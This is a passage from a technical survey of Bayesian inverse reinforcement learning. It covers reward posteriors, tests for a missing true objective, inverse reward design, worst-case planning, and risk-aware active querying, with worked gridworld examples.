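Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a joint MAP estimate of the reward and the expert's beliefs about the environment's dynamics. Their prior favours beliefs that predict the recorded transitions well, and a single parameter sets how accurate they expect the expert's beliefs to be. They say this reduces the ambiguity between rewards and beliefs only "to some extent". Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots when learning from a fixed dataset.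 This shows that the policies were good, but it is weaker evidence that the method separated rewards from beliefs correctly.

The likelihood also needs to model errors in the recorded demonstrations. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) considers a robot that watches a person sort onions while other workers block part of its view. The likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the ways the hidden steps could have gone, and allows for mistakes in what the robot did see. This method was faster and more accurate than an earlier one that alternates between guessing the hidden steps and updating the reward.

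Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare trajectories can provide evidence about situations missing from the demonstrations, though it demands more effort from them. Under the usual model, a person picks the better of two trajectories more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length would determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

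When a person compares two fragments, how much better one is can be inferred only from how often the person errs, because someone who never erred would reveal only the order. An agent needs the sizes of these differences in a random world, where it has to weigh a small gain against a small chance of a large loss. If people's errors don't follow the assumed pattern, the inferred sizes will be wrong. Answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. Comparisons still help because it is often easier to believe that a person answers a simple question sensibly than that the person plans well over many steps.

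### When the true objective is missing

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates in the pool, so one of them always wins, even if none is any good.

Suppose the true objective is the drying task, but the pool contains only "reach yellow, avoid red" and the same task with a six-step deadline. After a slip into water, an agent crosses a brown tile with probability 0.1 under the first candidate and 0.02 under the second. If we see five such detours and start with equal priors, the first candidate's posterior probability is 99.97%. But the probability of the five detours under that candidate is only 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 3 under the drying task, where each has a probability of 0.8. More demonstrations would raise the wrong candidate's posterior probability even further.

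To detect this, we have to check how well the winner predicts the data, as well as whether it beats its rivals. We can measure the fit with the surprise that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use to rank tasks. Each detour has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.3, so the five add up to 11.5. If the winner were the true objective, the total surprise of these five choices would be 1.6 on average. For longer demonstrations, we can simulate many sets of trajectories from the winner's policy and check how often they are as surprising as the real ones.

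Including the trivial task, which any behaviour satisfies, in the pool can reveal another problem. If random behaviour produces the detour 25% of the time, the trivial task makes the five detours about 98 times as probable as the winning candidate does. When the trivial task scores higher than every other candidate, the pool probably lacks the true objective or the model of the agent is wrong.

For rewards that depend only on the current tile, Cao and colleagues give an exact test. Such a reward cancels when we compare two actions a and b on the same tile, which leaves

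$$\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln\pi(b\mid s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,b]\big).$$

A single function V has to satisfy this equation for every tile and every pair of actions. In the gridworld, that is 192 independent comparisons with 64 unknowns, so for most policies no such V exists.

For example, a windless block of four tiles in the drying task might have water and a plain tile in opposite corners, with brown and yellow tiles in the other two. From the water, the agent prefers brown to yellow. From the plain tile, it prefers yellow if it is dry. But under a reward for tiles alone, its preference would be the same from both places, because it depends only on the difference in V between brown and yellow. A learner that sees the preference reverse can conclude that no such reward explains it. With real data the equations never hold exactly, so the learner must also judge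 whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce.

An unrestricted pool always passes this kind of test in a single world because, for any policy, there is a reward function over states and actions that explains it. This flexibility makes the pool unlikely to leave out the right reward, but it also makes a wrong choice hard to notice. The test can fail with two worlds, if no single reward explains the agent's behaviour in both. In that case, either the agent's reward changed or the model of the agent is wrong.

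### Acting on one candidate

Suppose the pool and the model are both right, and a wet robot is deciding whether to recharge. The plain task has a posterior probability of 0.4, and recharging now is worth +1 under it. Three versions of the drying rule have a probability of 0.2 each, and recharging now is worth −10 under all of them. The MAP estimate is the plain task, so a robot that relies on it recharges. The average over the posterior is

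$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times(-10)=-5.6.$$

By this average, recharging is worthwhile only if the plain task's probability is above 10/11, or 91%.

The plain task has the highest posterior probability here only because the pool splits the drying rule into three versions. If we merged them, the drying rule would have the highest probability, at 0.6. Continuous rewards have a similar problem, since the peak of the posterior moves when we use the logarithm of a lava penalty instead of the penalty itself. The average value of an action is −5.6 however we divide the pool, and it doesn't depend on the units of the weights either.

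Averaging can also lead to a risky choice. If the plain task had a probability of 0.95, the average would be +0.45 and the robot would recharge, despite a 5% chance of serious harm. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that planning with the mean reward discards the uncertainty the posterior was meant to preserve.

Inverse reward design treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. If w is the written reward and r* the true one, the likelihood is

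$$P(w\mid r^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid w)}[r^*(\xi)]\big).$$

A designer is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the world the designer had in mind. If that world had no lava, the written reward gives little evidence about how bad lava is, and the posterior includes both rewards that treat it as harmless and rewards that treat it as disastrous. The robot then samples rewards from the posterior and looks for a trajectory that does well under the worst of them, so in a new world with lava it will usually go around the lava.

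Worst-case planning requires the candidates to share a zero point. If refraining from recharging is worth 0 under every candidate, the worst case is −10 for recharging and 0 for refraining, so the robot refrains. Subtracting 20 from both options under the plain task doesn't change which option is better under that task, but the worst case becomes −19 for recharging and −20 for refraining, so the robot recharges. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) addresses this by measuring each reward against a fixed baseline. Even with a good baseline, a robot that plans for the worst case may refuse useful actions because of one very improbable candidate.

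Normalising this likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm needs a policy for every reward the designer could have written. With four weights and ten values each, that means 10,000 plans. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) stores sample trajectories for each written reward and reuses them for every candidate. It also shortens the normalising sum by asking the designer about only a few rewards at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each training world, then combines them as independent evidence. It plans with the posterior mean, which is simpler but discards the uncertainty.

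### Asking where the risk is highest

A robot can also use the posterior to decide when to ask for help. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the MAP policy but test it against the other plausible rewards:

1. Draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and compute the MAP policy.
2. For each state and each sampled reward, compute how much worse the MAP policy does than the best policy for that reward.
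3. For each state, find a loss that the policy exceeds under at most 5% of the rewards. This is its *value at risk*.
4. Ask the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, and update the posterior.
5. Stop when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

If the MAP policy in some state loses nothing under 90 of 100 sampled rewards and 10 under the rest, its average loss is 1 but its value at risk is 10. The robot asks about that state first. The limit on value at risk can be a percentage, such as 5% of the best achievable reward, so a user can understand it without knowing the scale of the rewards.

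In a gridworld with a barrier, where the robot could start in any state, random questions needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. The advantage over random questions was smaller in 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, probably because the dense features made random ones informative too.

Brown and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot performs a trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method, which chooses trajectories by how much information they are expected to give, learned more from each one than the risk-aware method did, but took 865.7 seconds to choose, compared with 0.0101 seconds. The paper's conclusion describes the risk-aware method as three orders of magnitude faster, though by these timings the difference is nearly five.

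In simulated table-setting tasks, the robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon. Over 100 trials, the value at risk was a valid upper limit on the worst placement error, and it became tighter with each demonstration. But the true preferences in those tests came from the same family of rewards that the robot considered. If that family lacks the true reward, the sampled rewards may all fail to reveal the danger, and the robot can stop asking for demonstrations too soon.
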